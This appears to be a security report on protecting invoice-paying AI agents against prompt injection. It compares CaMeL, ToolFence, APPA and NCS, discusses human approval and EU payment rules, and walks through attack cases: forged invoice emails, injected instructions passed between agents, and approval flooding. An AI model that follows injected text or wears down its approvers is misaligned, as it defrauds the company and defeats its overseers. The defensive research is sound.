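In one case from Parisel's example, one agent requests access to a software release and another decides whether to grant it. The requesting agent also writes the evidence that the deciding agent reads. Neither agent's permissions look alarming on their own, but the requester can influence the decision about its own request. The manufacturer would have the same problem if its payment agent relied on an invoice agent's report that an invoice was approved.

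The diagnosis is right, but the distance measure may miss the combinations that matter most for payments. In Parisel's example, an arrow connects two agents only if they are at least 0.219 apart. An invoice agent and a payment agent whose permissions all lay within finance would be at most about 0.055 apart, so there would be no arrow between them and the check for a manipulated approval would find nothing. A company could lower the threshold to 0.05, but would then have many more arrows to review. Parisel's method does separately flag any single agent that can approve its own access, much as auditors look for conflicting ERP roles.

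The diagram also shows only what could happen in principle, because drawing it doesn't involve testing whether one agent's text would change another's behaviour. Parisel presents it as a cautious screening tool and demonstrates it on an invented company, so the number of false alarms it would produce at a real company is not yet known. Its arrows connect agents, so an ordinary payment run or a link scanner would be missing unless someone added it. Even so, listing who writes what each agent reads is useful, and a company can do that without the formula.

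### What narrow credentials cost

Somebody has to find out which rights each task needs. Stripe suggests reading the code and the logs of past requests, giving a test key only the permissions that appear there, and adding more when a request fails. This works well for a program that makes the same calls every day. An agent may make different calls next month, and if a credit note or a foreign invoice requires a permission that never came up in testing, the agent's request will fail.

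Detailed permissions take even more work. Lodderstedt and colleagues list the steps, which include defining each type of permission, deciding how to show it to users, and programming every receiving system to check it. An older ERP system may be unable to read these permissions, so the manufacturer would need to put its own code in front of it, and that code would hold a login with broader access.

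The company also comes to depend on the authorisation server, because invoice processing stops if the server does. The load is trivial: with one token per system for each invoice, the manufacturer would need 2,000 tokens a month. But the server is an attractive target, since whoever controls it can issue tokens for anything. Jones and colleagues warn that a server that doesn't check who is making a request would let anyone holding a stolen token exchange it for others.

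When tasks fail, there is pressure to widen the agent's credentials. If 2% of invoices needed a right that the agent lacked, staff would have to handle ten a month, and someone would probably suggest a broader role. Repeated widening can leave accounts with permissions that nobody can justify, like those reviewers found in the consumer credit system. Stripe counters this by limiting some keys that haven't made a transfer or payout for more than 180 days.

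*OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* (Zehavi, 2026), a draft standard from June, proposes an error message that shows a program which permission details were insufficient and how to correct the request. This would save developers a lot of guessing, but an agent acting on a malicious email would get the same help. The authorisation server therefore shouldn't grant a wider permission just because the agent has asked for it correctly.

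## Which designs keep untrusted data from steering privileged actions?

The manufacturer's narrower agent can pay only accounts that staff have registered, but the model still chooses which of those accounts to pay and how much, and an email can influence both choices. *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) calls this within-tool hijacking. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to pay $100 to the recipient named in a bill, and injected text from another source gives a different account. The agent still calls the payment tool with the same amount, so checking the tool's name or the payment amount doesn't detect the attack.

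Some researchers change how the agent is built instead of trying to make the model harder to fool. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) set out the principle behind most of this work, which is that once a model has read untrusted text, that text must have no way to trigger a harmful action. They doubt that general-purpose agents built on current language models can meet this standard, so their patterns deliberately limit what an agent can do.

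### Fixing the plan before reading

In a plan-then-execute design, the model lists its tool calls before it reads any outside text, and the surrounding code runs only those calls. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an assistant to send today's schedule to his boss. The plan has two calls, one to read the calendar and one to email the boss. A malicious calendar entry can't add a third call or change the recipient, but it can rewrite the body of the email.

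Fixing an agent's plan before it reads untrusted data leaves the most important part of a supplier payment unprotected: the account and the amount. The plan might be to read the invoice and then pay the supplier, with those two details left blank until the agent has read the invoice. Text injected into the invoice can't make the agent share files or change supplier records, but it can still determine which account is paid and how much.

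IPIGuard, a defence that Li and colleagues compared with their own, plans the agent's tool calls as a graph and allows few additions while the agent runs. It stopped most attacks in AgentDojo's short tasks but did much worse on AgentLAB, a benchmark that spreads each attack over several records the agent reads during a long task. With the model Qwen3-max, 45.4% of the AgentLAB attacks still succeeded, compared with 76.3% without a defence.

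A company can tighten the pattern by restricting what each reader may return. Suppose an agent has to find this month's invoices in a folder and email them to the accounts department. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest giving each file to a separate model that can only answer yes or no to whether the file is an invoice. An attacker who plants a malicious file can then only get that file counted as an invoice, which they could also do by sending a real invoice.

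### One model that plans and one that reads

In 2023, Simon Willison proposed splitting the agent into two models. A privileged model receives the user's request and can call tools but never sees outside text, which is read by a quarantined model that has no tools. When the quarantined model extracts an account number from an email, ordinary code stores it under a placeholder name. The privileged model can then write "pay the account in placeholder 1" without seeing the number, and the code inserts it when it calls the tool.

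Instructions hidden in the email therefore never reach the model that chooses the actions. But the email can still cause the quarantined model to extract the wrong account number, and the code will pass that number to the payment tool. The two-model pattern also needs a check on the extracted value. The best-known design that adds one is CaMeL, which Google DeepMind researchers published in 2025.

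### One supplier payment through CaMeL

CaMeL's privileged model writes its plan as a program in a restricted form of Python. As *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains, an interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program, calls the tools and sends outside text to the quarantined model. It also attaches to each value a record of where the value came from and who may read it. A value computed from other values inherits their origins. Before each tool call, a short function written in advance checks the arguments and their records, then allows or denies the call. In their own system, Nikolaou and colleagues express a rule that forbids sending money if the recipient or the amount came from an untrusted source.

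Suppose a clerk at the manufacturer asks the agent to pay the valve supplier's €4,000 invoice. A dishonest packaging supplier has sent an email in the valve supplier's name, with its own account number in it. The packaging supplier is registered too, so the payment service would accept that account. The privileged model writes this plan:

```python
email   = read_invoice_email("valve supplier")
invoice = extract(email, ["account", "amount"])  # quarantined model
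pay(account=invoice.account, amount=invoice.amount)
```

The account number carries the provenance label "from email", and the manufacturer's payment rule requires "from approved supplier record". The interpreter refuses the call. It doesn't matter how convincing the email was, because the rule never looks at the wording. A plan that satisfies the rule takes both values from the company's own records:

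```python
supplier = supplier_record("valve supplier")
order    = approved_order("valve supplier")
pay(account=supplier.account, amount=order.amount)
```

This payment passes and goes to the valve supplier, whatever account number the email contains.

The result depends on the label surviving storage and on the agent having no permission to edit supplier records. If the ERP system stores only the account number, a number the agent copied from an email into a supplier record would come back labelled "from approved supplier record".

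The supplier's name also has to come from the clerk. If the clerk asks the agent to pay everything that arrived today, the name comes from each email. The choice of account then depends on something an outsider wrote, even though the account number is in an approved record, so a strict rule would block the payment. The manufacturer could decide that looking up the account in the supplier records is enough, but a forged email could then determine which registered supplier gets paid.

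### A false invoice that passes

Now suppose the packaging supplier sends an invoice under its own name for a €4,000 repair that never took place, and the clerk believes it and asks the agent to pay. The account comes from the supplier's approved record, which satisfies that part of the rule. But the repair has no purchase order, so the amount has to come from the invoice. Requiring every amount to come from an approved order would stop this payment, along with every genuine bill that has no order. If the manufacturer instead accepts amounts from invoices up to the €5,000 limit, the agent pays the false invoice.

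CaMeL has worked correctly here even if the value is false, because a provenance label records only where a value came from. Similarly, the false stock claims that steered AP2's shopping agents passed A-VIP's comparison with the merchant's listing, because that comparison doesn't check whether the listing itself is true.

### How CaMeL performs in tests

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL with five models on a version of AgentDojo that divides each task among several agents. When each agent ran CaMeL separately, the average attack success rate fell from 12.9% to 0.2%. For GPT-4.1, the most vulnerable of the five, it fell from 36.1% to 0.5%.

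The researchers gave these agents no rules about arguments because they wanted to test only whether outside text could change the plan. An agent set up this way would still have paid the packaging supplier in the forged email. AgentDojo doesn't test this weakness much. Li and colleagues sorted its attacks and found that only 85 of 609, about 14%, kept the intended tool and changed an argument.

Agents also complete fewer tasks under CaMeL. On AssetOpsBench, in which a coordinating agent delegates professional tasks to four others, the completion rate fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and by an average of 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. This is partly because the planner must write code to handle a tool's output before seeing any of it. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add a full description of the output format to every tool before CaMeL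 worked reasonably well.

Adding rules about arguments further reduces the number of tasks an agent completes. Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL with its rules switched on, using the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, on AgentDojo's 97 tasks without attacks. It completed 49 and blocked at least 17. In the banking tasks, it completed 6 of 16 and blocked at least 6. Many of AgentDojo's payments take the payee and amount from a file, so a rule against untrusted payees would block them even if the file were legitimate. A better model would write fewer faulty plans, but it still couldn't complete a task if a rule forbids what the user asked for.

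### When one agent passes text to another

CaMeL's protection can disappear when several agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each running CaMeL with GPT-5.2. One agent fetched information from a database, another sent messages, and a third coordinated them. The coordinating agent received a request to summarise job applicants' details and send them to a colleague on Slack. The researchers had put an instruction in the database to email the details to an outside address.

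The database agent and the coordinating agent both treated that text as data, and their plans didn't change. But the coordinating agent then put the summary in its instruction to the messaging agent, which treated the whole instruction as coming from its user and planned an email to the attacker as well as the Slack message. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering. They also prove that a hierarchy of agents is generally vulnerable to it if any tool returns untrusted data and the agents can freely put that data into instructions.

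One design splits every request between agents into an instruction and a set of stored values. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output, and the receiving agent's planner can't see the stored values. No attack succeeded against this design on any of the five models, and its average task completion rate on AssetOpsBench was only 3.2 points lower than that of separate CaMeL agents. Outside data can still determine which branch of a plan runs, for example if the plan pays one supplier when an invoice is marked urgent and another when it isn't.

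If the manufacturer split its work between an invoice agent and a payment agent, it would need this kind of separation. The text messages that SAP's Joule sends to outside agents have no separate place for untrusted values.

### Who writes the rules?

The manufacturer's payment rule is easy to write because its agent does the same job all month. An agent that receives different requests every hour needs different rules for each. Progent, a rule system for tool calls, has a model write the narrowest permissions that fit the user's request. Ordinary code then enforces those permissions, and the system can update them as the task proceeds.

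Progent did well when attackers adapted their text to the defended agent. *AutoDojo* reports that, with GPT-4o-mini, its attacks succeeded 7.7% of the time against Progent, compared with 52.4% without a defence. DRIFT, a similar system, also uses a model to judge whether instructions conflict with the user's task. Adaptive attacks raised the attack success rate against DRIFT from 2.6% to 6.4%, probably because attackers can mislead the judging model too.

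A model can also write poor rules. *From Neural Intent to Cryptographic Authorization* (Weng, Weng et al., 2026) found that GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-Chat sometimes wrote Progent permissions too loose to block injected calls.

ToolFence, a system by Li and colleagues, has a model turn the user's request into rules about each argument before the model reads anything else. For the bill payment, the rule requires the recipient to come from the bill the user named. Unlike a ban on all outside data, this allows the genuine payment but blocks an account number from any other source. Removing the argument checks raised attack success on one benchmark from 5.1% to 24.0%. An attacker who can alter the bill can still choose the recipient.

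Some rules concern the order of events. The three-way match protects the manufacturer only if it happens before payment, but CaMeL checks each call separately and has no natural way to express that. CaMeLoT, the extension by Nikolaou and colleagues, analyses the whole plan before any of it runs. Adapted to a payment, one of its patterns reads:

`A[ ¬pay U match ]`

On every path through the program, the plan must not call the payment tool until it has called the match. If a path breaks this rule, CaMeLoT describes the path to the planning model, which can try to repair the plan. In a test with seven deliberately unsafe plans for a security team, CaMeLoT caught all seven and a simplified CaMeL caught one, though the researchers had chosen rules that CaMeL can't express. The rule confirms only that the match is called first, so the payment tool would still have to check the match's result.

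### Information-flow control and the way back from a block

CaMeL is a form of information-flow control, a method that tracks data through a system and restricts where it may go. *FIDES*, a related design from Microsoft (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), labels data for both trustworthiness and confidentiality and uses fixed rules to decide which tool calls to allow. Such a system can keep one label for everything the model has read so far, instead of labelling only individual values.

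Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026), in *APPA*, define a label as a pair. R is the set of people who may read the data, and t is its level of trust. When the model reads two pieces of data, the system combines their labels:

`(R₁, t₁) ∧ (R₂, t₂) = (R₁ ∩ R₂, min(t₁, t₂))`

Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives the example of an employee, Alex, whose agent is answering his email. Priya has sent Alex confidential sales figures, and Marco has asked what they are. The agent reads both emails, so its reply may go only to people entitled to read both. Only Alex is, so the system stops the agent from sending the figures to Marco without approval. Nobody attacked the agent in this example, so the check also prevents ordinary mistakes.

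The second half of the formula is a problem for an invoice agent because one email from outside lowers the trust level of the whole session. If payments require a trusted session, the agent can't pay anything after opening its first invoice. Reading an approved supplier record afterwards doesn't help, because the session keeps the lowest trust level of anything it has read.

Agentic Permissions Policy Algebra (APPA) offers ways to continue safely after such a block. If the agent skipped a required step, it can complete that step and try again. A person, program or other model named in advance as an authority can approve the blocked call without raising the session's trust level. An approved program can clean the data, for instance by removing secrets. The agent can also open the risky document in a temporary branch that returns only a few fields in a fixed format.

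The manufacturer would probably use a branch for each invoice. The branch would read the email and return a supplier number, an order number and an amount up to €5,000. APPA would then discard everything else the branch had read, and the main session would never contain the email. A malicious invoice could still make the branch return €4,999 instead of €4,000, since both fit the format. Kravchenko and colleagues acknowledge this and leave the company to decide whether to trust a value that has passed the format check.

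APPA also checks a call before the agent reads the data involved. One test tool reads a confidential ledger and emails it in a single step. A system that checked only the session's current label would allow the call and detect the leak only after the email was sent. APPA adds the ledger's label first, so it blocks the email.

Much of APPA's usefulness comes from helping the agent recover after a block. On Bench-Corp, a set of 20 multi-step office scenarios, the agent using GPT-5.6 Luna completed 88% of tasks. Completion fell to 56.5% without branches and 35.0% without suggestions for clearing a block. No attack succeeded in any of these versions. Across Bench-Corp and another benchmark, no attack on APPA succeeded in 1,320 trials, but the trials repeated the same 44 task designs, so they are weaker evidence than 1,320 different attacks would be.

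In published comparisons, Kravchenko and colleagues recorded attack success rates of 26% to 35% against FIDES on Bench-Corp, and Weng and colleagues found 19.4% on AgentDojo with DeepSeek-Chat. FIDES applies whatever rules its users write, and the rules in the Bench-Corp test didn't cover exact recipients or the order of steps. The figures better reflect how FIDES performs when a company leaves gaps in its rules than the best it can do.

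### Signed instructions in a fixed order

Weng and colleagues propose the strictest design, called Neural Cryptographic Services (NCS). A staff member writes the steps of a task in advance, with the tool and permitted arguments for each, and signs the list. The agent can propose any call, but ordinary code carries it out only if it matches the current step.

The list uses hashes, the short fingerprints that also tie AP2's mandates together. Leaving out some details, each step includes the fingerprint of the one after it:

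`stepᵢ = instructionᵢ + hash(stepᵢ₊₁)`

The signer fingerprints the steps from last to first, then signs the first step's fingerprint together with the number of steps. The system verifies only this one signature, at the start. It then compares each step's fingerprint with the one it expects, and releases the next step only after the current one has run. Changing, inserting, removing or reordering a step breaks the chain of fingerprints.

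For the valve order, the listed steps might be to read the invoice, compare it with the order, and then pay €4,000 to the supplier's registered account. If the forged email led the agent to propose the packaging supplier's account, the call would fail because that account isn't in the signed step.

Weng and colleagues tested NCS on 85 financial tasks in which injected text changed the arguments of an otherwise correct call. Without protection, attacks succeeded 51.8% of the time with DeepSeek-Chat and 100% with GPT-4o-mini. With NCS, none succeeded, which is expected because the correct arguments were already in the signed instructions. GPT-5's unprotected rate was only 9.4% because it produced just 12 usable calls, 8 of which had the attacker's arguments.

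Somebody has to know the right arguments before the agent starts. This works for an invoice with a purchase order, because the manager who approves the order could sign the payment step at the same time, but not for an electricity bill, whose amount nobody knows until it arrives. The signer can allow a range or a list instead of a single value, but an attacker can then choose any value it allows. If a clerk copies the details from a forged invoice into the list, the fraudulent payment will pass the signature check.

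If staff specify everything in advance, the company may not need an agent. Weng and colleagues agree that ordinary workflow software is enough when all the inputs are structured. They see a use for NCS where a model has to interpret messy documents but shouldn't decide what happens next. They exclude open-ended work such as research and coding.

### What the designs cost

The table gives one main result for each design that researchers have measured.

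| Design | Test | Attack success, without → with | Tasks completed, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed plan (IPIGuard) | AgentDojo, Qwen3-max (Li and colleagues) | 21.2% → 1.8% | 66.3% → 63.5% |
| Progent | AgentDojo, GPT-4o-mini, adaptive attacks (*AutoDojo*) | 52.4% → 7.7% | At most 7 points lower |
| ToolFence | AgentDojo, Qwen3-max (Li and colleagues) | 21.2% → 0.0% | 66.3% → 64.3% |
| CaMeL | AgentDojo, Qwen3-max (Li and colleagues) | 21.2% → 0.0% | 66.3% → 43.1% |
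| APPA | Bench-Corp, three models (Kravchenko and colleagues) | 30.0–39.5% → 0.0% | 90.0–92.5% → 88–90% |
| NCS | AgentDojo, DeepSeek-Chat (Weng and colleagues) | 69.4% → 0.0% | 83.3% → 75.0% |

The Qwen3-max rows come from one study and can be compared with each other, but the rest come from tests with different models, tasks and attacks. APPA's task figures include runs with attacks, while the others count only ordinary tasks without attacks. The results for ToolFence, APPA and NCS come from the people who designed them. Nobody seems to have measured the basic two-model pattern separately.

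A result of 0.0% on one benchmark may not carry over to another. Li and colleagues found that 35.2% of AgentLAB's long attacks succeeded against CaMeL with Qwen3-max, and 29.4% against ToolFence. They don't explain how the attacks got past CaMeL, but harmful values may have been included in calls the plan allowed.

Critics object most to the loss of flexibility. An agent can't plan its actions in advance if the user asks it to do everything on a to-do list it hasn't read. On AgentDojo's tasks of this kind, Progent and DRIFT often permit only tools that read data, according to *AutoDojo*. This stops the attack but probably also prevents the agent from doing what the user wanted. Legitimate tasks can depend on outside instructions too. In an example from Li and colleagues, a website emails the user a one-time code and asks for it on the next page, so the agent has to follow directions the user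 never gave.

Designers respond to this loss in different ways. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues accept it and recommend building agents for particular jobs. Li and colleagues send unplanned steps to a separate model for review. Without that review, the share of tasks completed under attack fell from 44.3% to 35.8% in one test. Peters-Gill and colleagues expect better models to cope more easily with the restrictions. Their results partly support this, but the loss was still large, at 13.4 points, with two of the strongest models they could test.

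Speed is a smaller problem for the manufacturer. Li and colleagues timed a sample of tasks and found that CaMeL took 12.95 times as long as an unprotected agent, and ToolFence 1.63 times as long. An invoice that took one minute would take about 13 with CaMeL. That delay hardly matters for a bill due in 30 days, though a customer waiting in a chat window would notice it.

Writing and maintaining the rules may be the greatest practical obstacle. For every tool on a new MCP server, Microsoft's experimental gateway requires a description of the output, a function that works out the output's labels, and a rule for when the tool may run. Microsoft suggests choosing cautious defaults based on hints that some MCP tools already carry, such as whether a tool only reads data. APPA lets a company start with unlabelled tools and refuses any sensitive call that depends on data whose origin is still unknown.

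### What has reached products

Microsoft has gone furthest in turning this research into products. In May 2026, it announced that FIDES was part of Agent Framework, its software for building agents. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) describes an agent that sorts bug reports, one of which contains a hidden instruction to read a file of passwords and post it in a public comment. The model may follow the instruction and read the file, but the system labels the session private and blocks the comment. By default, the framework also hides untrusted text from the main model and sends it to a second model that has no tools.

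Microsoft calls the feature experimental, and developers have to turn it on. By default, it treats unlabelled tools as trusted and their data as public. If the manufacturer forgot to label its mailbox, every invoice email would count as trusted, and the payment rule would let the forged account number through. Microsoft has asked developers whether it should reverse this default, and for a company that pays invoices, it clearly should.

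GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent that runs in a terminal, has a similar experimental option that covers only some of GitHub's own tools. Microsoft says GitHub's MCP server can also label its results if a customer asks. The other designs are at an earlier stage. CaMeL has public research code, which Nikolaou and colleagues built on, and NCS is a prototype. There is little sign that any company relied on one of these designs for supplier payments by late 2026.

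Nearly all the manufacturer's invoices go through the same steps, so its programmers could write the plan once, as ordinary code, without waiting for a finished product. A model with no tools would read each email and return the invoice number, the order number and the amount. The code would look up the order, take the account from the supplier record, run the match and pay. Staff would handle the invoices that don't follow those steps. This would give the manufacturer most of CaMeL's protection without a model that plans.

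## When does human approval help?

Even if ordinary code paid every invoice that matched an order, the manufacturer's staff would still have to decide about the rest, such as bills without an order and changes of bank account. Many companies go further and ask a person to approve everything important that an agent proposes. This is a real boundary only if the person can see what is about to happen and the agent can't give the approval itself.

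### What a sound approval requires

*Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) sets two conditions for human approval to help. An attacker who controls the agent must be unable to produce the approval, and the approval must cover exactly the action that follows. A "reply yes to continue" message in the agent's chat fails because the agent writes the question and anyone with access to the chat can answer it. Sending the question to a manager's phone doesn't help much if the agent still writes the text, because the manager approves a description that may not match the payment.

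Their own design, Agent Step-Up (ASU), places a gateway on a separate machine between the agent and the payment service. For a €4,000 payment to the valve supplier, it would work like this:

1. The agent requests the payment. The gateway stores the request with all its arguments and computes a hash of it.
2. The gateway writes what appears on the manager's phone, using the stored request. Any explanation from the agent goes in a box marked as untrusted.
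3. The manager approves, and the phone signs the hash with a key that the agent can't reach.
4. The gateway carries out the stored request once. The approval then lapses, and it also lapses if too much time passes.

An approver's decision can depend on who describes the action. In one test, an agent tried to email a report to the user's boss and secretly copy in an attacker. Fifteen language models, acting as approvers, all approved the email when they read the agent's description and all refused it when they read the gateway's description. Across a wider set of attacks, using the gateway's descriptions raised the share the models caught from 30% to 98%, but the models also refused 16% of harmless requests that resembled attacks. No people took part, so the test doesn't show whether a busy manager would read the descriptions as carefully.

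Kodathala and colleagues audited ten systems for running agents and found that in four of the eight they could test for this, an action could change after a person had approved it. None of the seven they tested for flooding limited how many approval requests an agent could make in one run, so an agent could keep asking until someone gave in. ASU does set limits, but flooding still worked 45% to 60% of the time against a simulated human approver.

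AP2's trusted surface follows the same principle by keeping language models off the consent screen. The manufacturer could build a similar screen for supplier payments:

| Item on the screen | Where the code gets it | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Payee and account | The payment request, with the date the supplier record last changed | An account that someone replaced yesterday |
| Amount | The payment request | A price above the agreed one |
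| Purpose | The purchase order and goods receipt | A bill for something nobody ordered |
| Explanation | The agent, marked as untrusted | Nothing the manager should rely on |

A payment can look correct on its own and still be the last step of a fraud. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case, in which a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an auditor only the totals. Injected text leads the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a file and then ask for approval to send it. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file has an ordinary name, so the problem is visible only in the earlier steps.

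Hossain and colleagues tested four approval screens on 80 volunteers. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, half of them about harmful requests.

| What the screen showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The details, the user's original limits and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
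| The same facts, with a statement of their combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from showing more facts. The benefit of arranging them better is uncertain, because the 95% interval for the adjusted difference in harmful approvals runs from 20 points lower to 4 points higher. When the harm depended on a chain of earlier steps, reviewers approved 7 out of 30 requests with both of the fuller screens. A false account number that moves from an email to a supplier record to a payment is such a chain, so the manufacturer shouldn't rely on a manager to connect the steps.

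The volunteers also became slightly more suspicious of harmless requests, refusing 14% of them on the best screen. If the manufacturer's staff refused genuine invoices at the same rate, about 70 of the 500 each month would need a second look. Accounts staff who know their suppliers would probably refuse fewer.

### Dynamic linking

EU payment law offers a precedent for tying an approval to one action. Under the second Payment Services Directive (PSD2), banks must apply strong customer authentication to most online payments, which requires two independent proofs of identity, such as a password and a registered phone. Article 5 of Delegated Regulation 2018/389 adds a requirement called dynamic linking. The bank must make the payer aware of the amount and the payee, and the authentication code must be specific to both, so that a change to either invalidates the code.

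According to the law firm Osborne Clarke, payments started by AI agents remain subject to PSD2 and its authentication rules, and no special regime applies to them. If a manager approved €4,000 for a valve supplier and the agent then substituted another account, the bank would have to reject the authentication code.

The rule assumes that the payer reads the details and produces the code. If the agent's software can read the code from a mailbox or holds the key that generates it, the payment may go through without anyone seeing the payee. Dynamic linking also protects only the payment that the payer saw. If the agent has already put a thief's account in the supplier record, the bank will tie the code to that account. The code doesn't cover the purpose of the payment either, so it wouldn't stop payment of an invoice for a repair that never happened.

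Companies often approve payments in batches, which makes the details harder to check. For a batch, the code has to be specific to the total and to the payees. One file might contain thousands of account numbers, according to a question submitted to the EBA, the EU's banking authority. Suppose the manufacturer paid 25 average invoices together, for €100,000. Replacing one account number before approval would leave the total unchanged, and the manager would have to spot the wrong number among 25.

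Some company payments may not need such a code. Article 17 of the regulation exempts dedicated payment systems that only businesses can use, provided the authorities are satisfied with their security. The manufacturer would have to ask its payment service whether this applies. Another questioner argued to the EBA that long-lived tokens tied to a user, instead of to one payment, may undermine dynamic linking. This argument is not a ruling, but the agent's original standing login raises the same concern.

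### Does the name match the account?

Before a payer authorises a transfer, their bank can also ask the payee's bank whether the payee's name matches the account number, and warn the payer of any mismatch. The EU's Instant Payments Regulation requires payment providers to offer this check for both standard and instant transfers (The Payments Association, *Agentic commerce will be won on trust not automation*). The main deadline for providers in EU countries outside the euro area is 9 July 2027, according to Salvador's *EU banks outside the euro area face a January deadline* (2026).

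The check would catch an order that named the valve supplier but gave someone else's account. It would pass an order in which the agent had copied both the name and the account from a thief's invoice, because the two would match. The name should therefore come from a supplier record that the agent can't edit.

At present, a payer can usually go ahead despite a mismatch. When an agent starts the payment, the warning may go only to the agent's software, and the model might continue anyway. The manufacturer's own code should stop the payment and alert a person. The regulation also lets business customers opt out of the check when they submit payments in batches, which would be a poor choice for a company whose agent prepares the batch.

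A new Payment Services Regulation (PSR) would tighten the rule. Under the agreement described in the European Parliament's *Payment services deal*, a provider would have to refuse the order and tell the payer if the name and account didn't match. The PSR isn't law yet. Berryman's *Two EU sites, two clocks* (2026) reported in early November that the Council of the EU had adopted its position on 29 October 2026 by 27 votes to none, with Parliament's second reading, signature and publication still to come. According to Mondaq's *PSD3 and PSR final compromise texts published*, most of the regulation will apply 21 months after it enters into force, and the articles on checking payees after 27 months. If it entered into force in March 2027, banks would have until June 2029 to comply with those articles.

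### Approval fatigue

People who see many similar approval requests tend to stop reading them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue. Most of the evidence comes from coding agents, which may ask for permission dozens of times a day.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of the commands are probably safe, so that figure alone doesn't prove that users are careless. Anthropic therefore had a research company hire 1,053 professional testers and replace one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

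Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making the automated check its default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also weren't working on their own projects. But the fall during a session is hard to dismiss. Users also reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. Some may simply prefer another plan, but the figure suggests that people pay more attention to a few substantial questions than to many small ones.

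In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of emails, travel and shopping. Those who had to decide on all 18 actions averaged less than eight seconds per decision and approved 40.3% of the actions that went beyond the assigned task. The figure falls to 32% without one of those actions, a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which 30 of the 34 people allowed and many users might welcome.

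Yan also let some participants write standing rules, which did worse. Participants set 81% of their rules to "ask", so they still had to make most decisions during the day, and they approved 67% of the out-of-task actions they saw. A company can avoid part of this problem by setting firm rules itself, such as a ban on paying any account that staff haven't registered.

The studies differ widely in how many bad requests people caught. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers refused 45% of them with the plainest screen, while Anthropic's testers refused 13.6%. Half the requests the volunteers saw were harmful, but the testers saw only one dangerous command per session. That rarity probably explains part of the gap, and false invoices are likely to be even rarer. But an experienced clerk can understand an invoice much more easily than many people can understand a computer command.

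Too many approval prompts can also lead people to turn them off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that 80 involved automatic approval, which some users choose to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or deadlines rather than growing trust. An agent's permissions therefore shouldn't widen just because someone keeps approving its actions.

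A company can test whether its approvals work. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends measuring how long reviewers take and how often they reject or edit a proposal. It also suggests planting proposals that contain a serious error and having software block any that the reviewer approves. The manufacturer could plant one false payment a week. If staff approved most of them, the approval step would be giving little protection.

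### Five approvals a day or twenty-five

With 20 working days in a month, approving all 500 invoices means 25 decisions a day. Approving only the 100 above €5,000 means five.

| Rule | Decisions a day | Time at 33 seconds each | Invoices paid without a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every invoice | 25 | 14 minutes | None |
| Approve invoices above €5,000 | 5 | 3 minutes | 400 a month |

The 33 seconds comes from the best screen in Hossain and colleagues' study. Opening the order and the delivery record might take ten times as long, or about 2.3 hours a day for 25 invoices and less than half an hour for five. The manufacturer could make time for either, but five careful checks would probably catch more than 25 hurried ones.

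Sage Intacct's *Procure to Pay workflow controls*, from a maker of accounting and ERP software, explains that companies commonly exempt very small purchase orders from approval so staff can concentrate on larger ones. But the 400 invoices exempt under the manufacturer's threshold could be worth almost €1.5 million of the monthly €2 million, because the 100 larger ones are only certain to total more than €500,000. A false invoice for €4,900 would never reach a person, and a dishonest supplier could split a €20,000 claim into five invoices of €4,000.

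The daily limit of €5,000 per supplier would catch the five invoices if they arrived on the same day, but not if they came on separate days. A monthly limit for each supplier would cover that case. The manufacturer could also pick small invoices at random for review. If it checked 5% of the 400, staff would have one extra invoice a day to review. A supplier who sent ten false invoices would have about a 40% chance of having at least one selected (1 − 0.95¹⁰), though the reviewer would still have to recognise it as false.

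Changes to a supplier's bank details need human approval even when the next invoice is small, because all later payments will go to the new account.

### Confirming a new bank account

Fraudsters posing as suppliers often ask for payment to a new account, as Insightful Accountant's *How finance can use technology for greater control* describes. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received 21,442 complaints about business email compromise in 2024, with losses of about $2.77 billion, or roughly $130,000 per complaint. These figures also include scams that don't involve altered bank details, so they give only a rough idea of the scale.

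Strong authentication doesn't stop fraud in which a genuine employee approves the payment. The EBA (2025) and the European Central Bank found that it had helped reduce payment fraud, but that fraudsters were adapting.

Checking a supplier's new account number against the email or attached invoice doesn't help if the same thief wrote both. Someone has to ask the supplier through a separate channel, normally by calling a phone number the company had before the request arrived, because a number in the email may belong to the thief. Kodathala and colleagues recount a case from another study in which two agents correctly distrusted a suspicious email, but then checked it by asking the owner's possibly compromised chat account to confirm its own identity.

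The stored phone number needs as much protection as the bank account. If the agent could edit it, an attacker could change the number one week and the account the next, and the clerk's call would go to the attacker. To keep duties separate, the person who makes the call shouldn't also release the first payment to the new account.

The manufacturer spends little time on these calls because suppliers rarely change banks. If five did so in a month and each check took 15 minutes, the checks would take 75 minutes in total.

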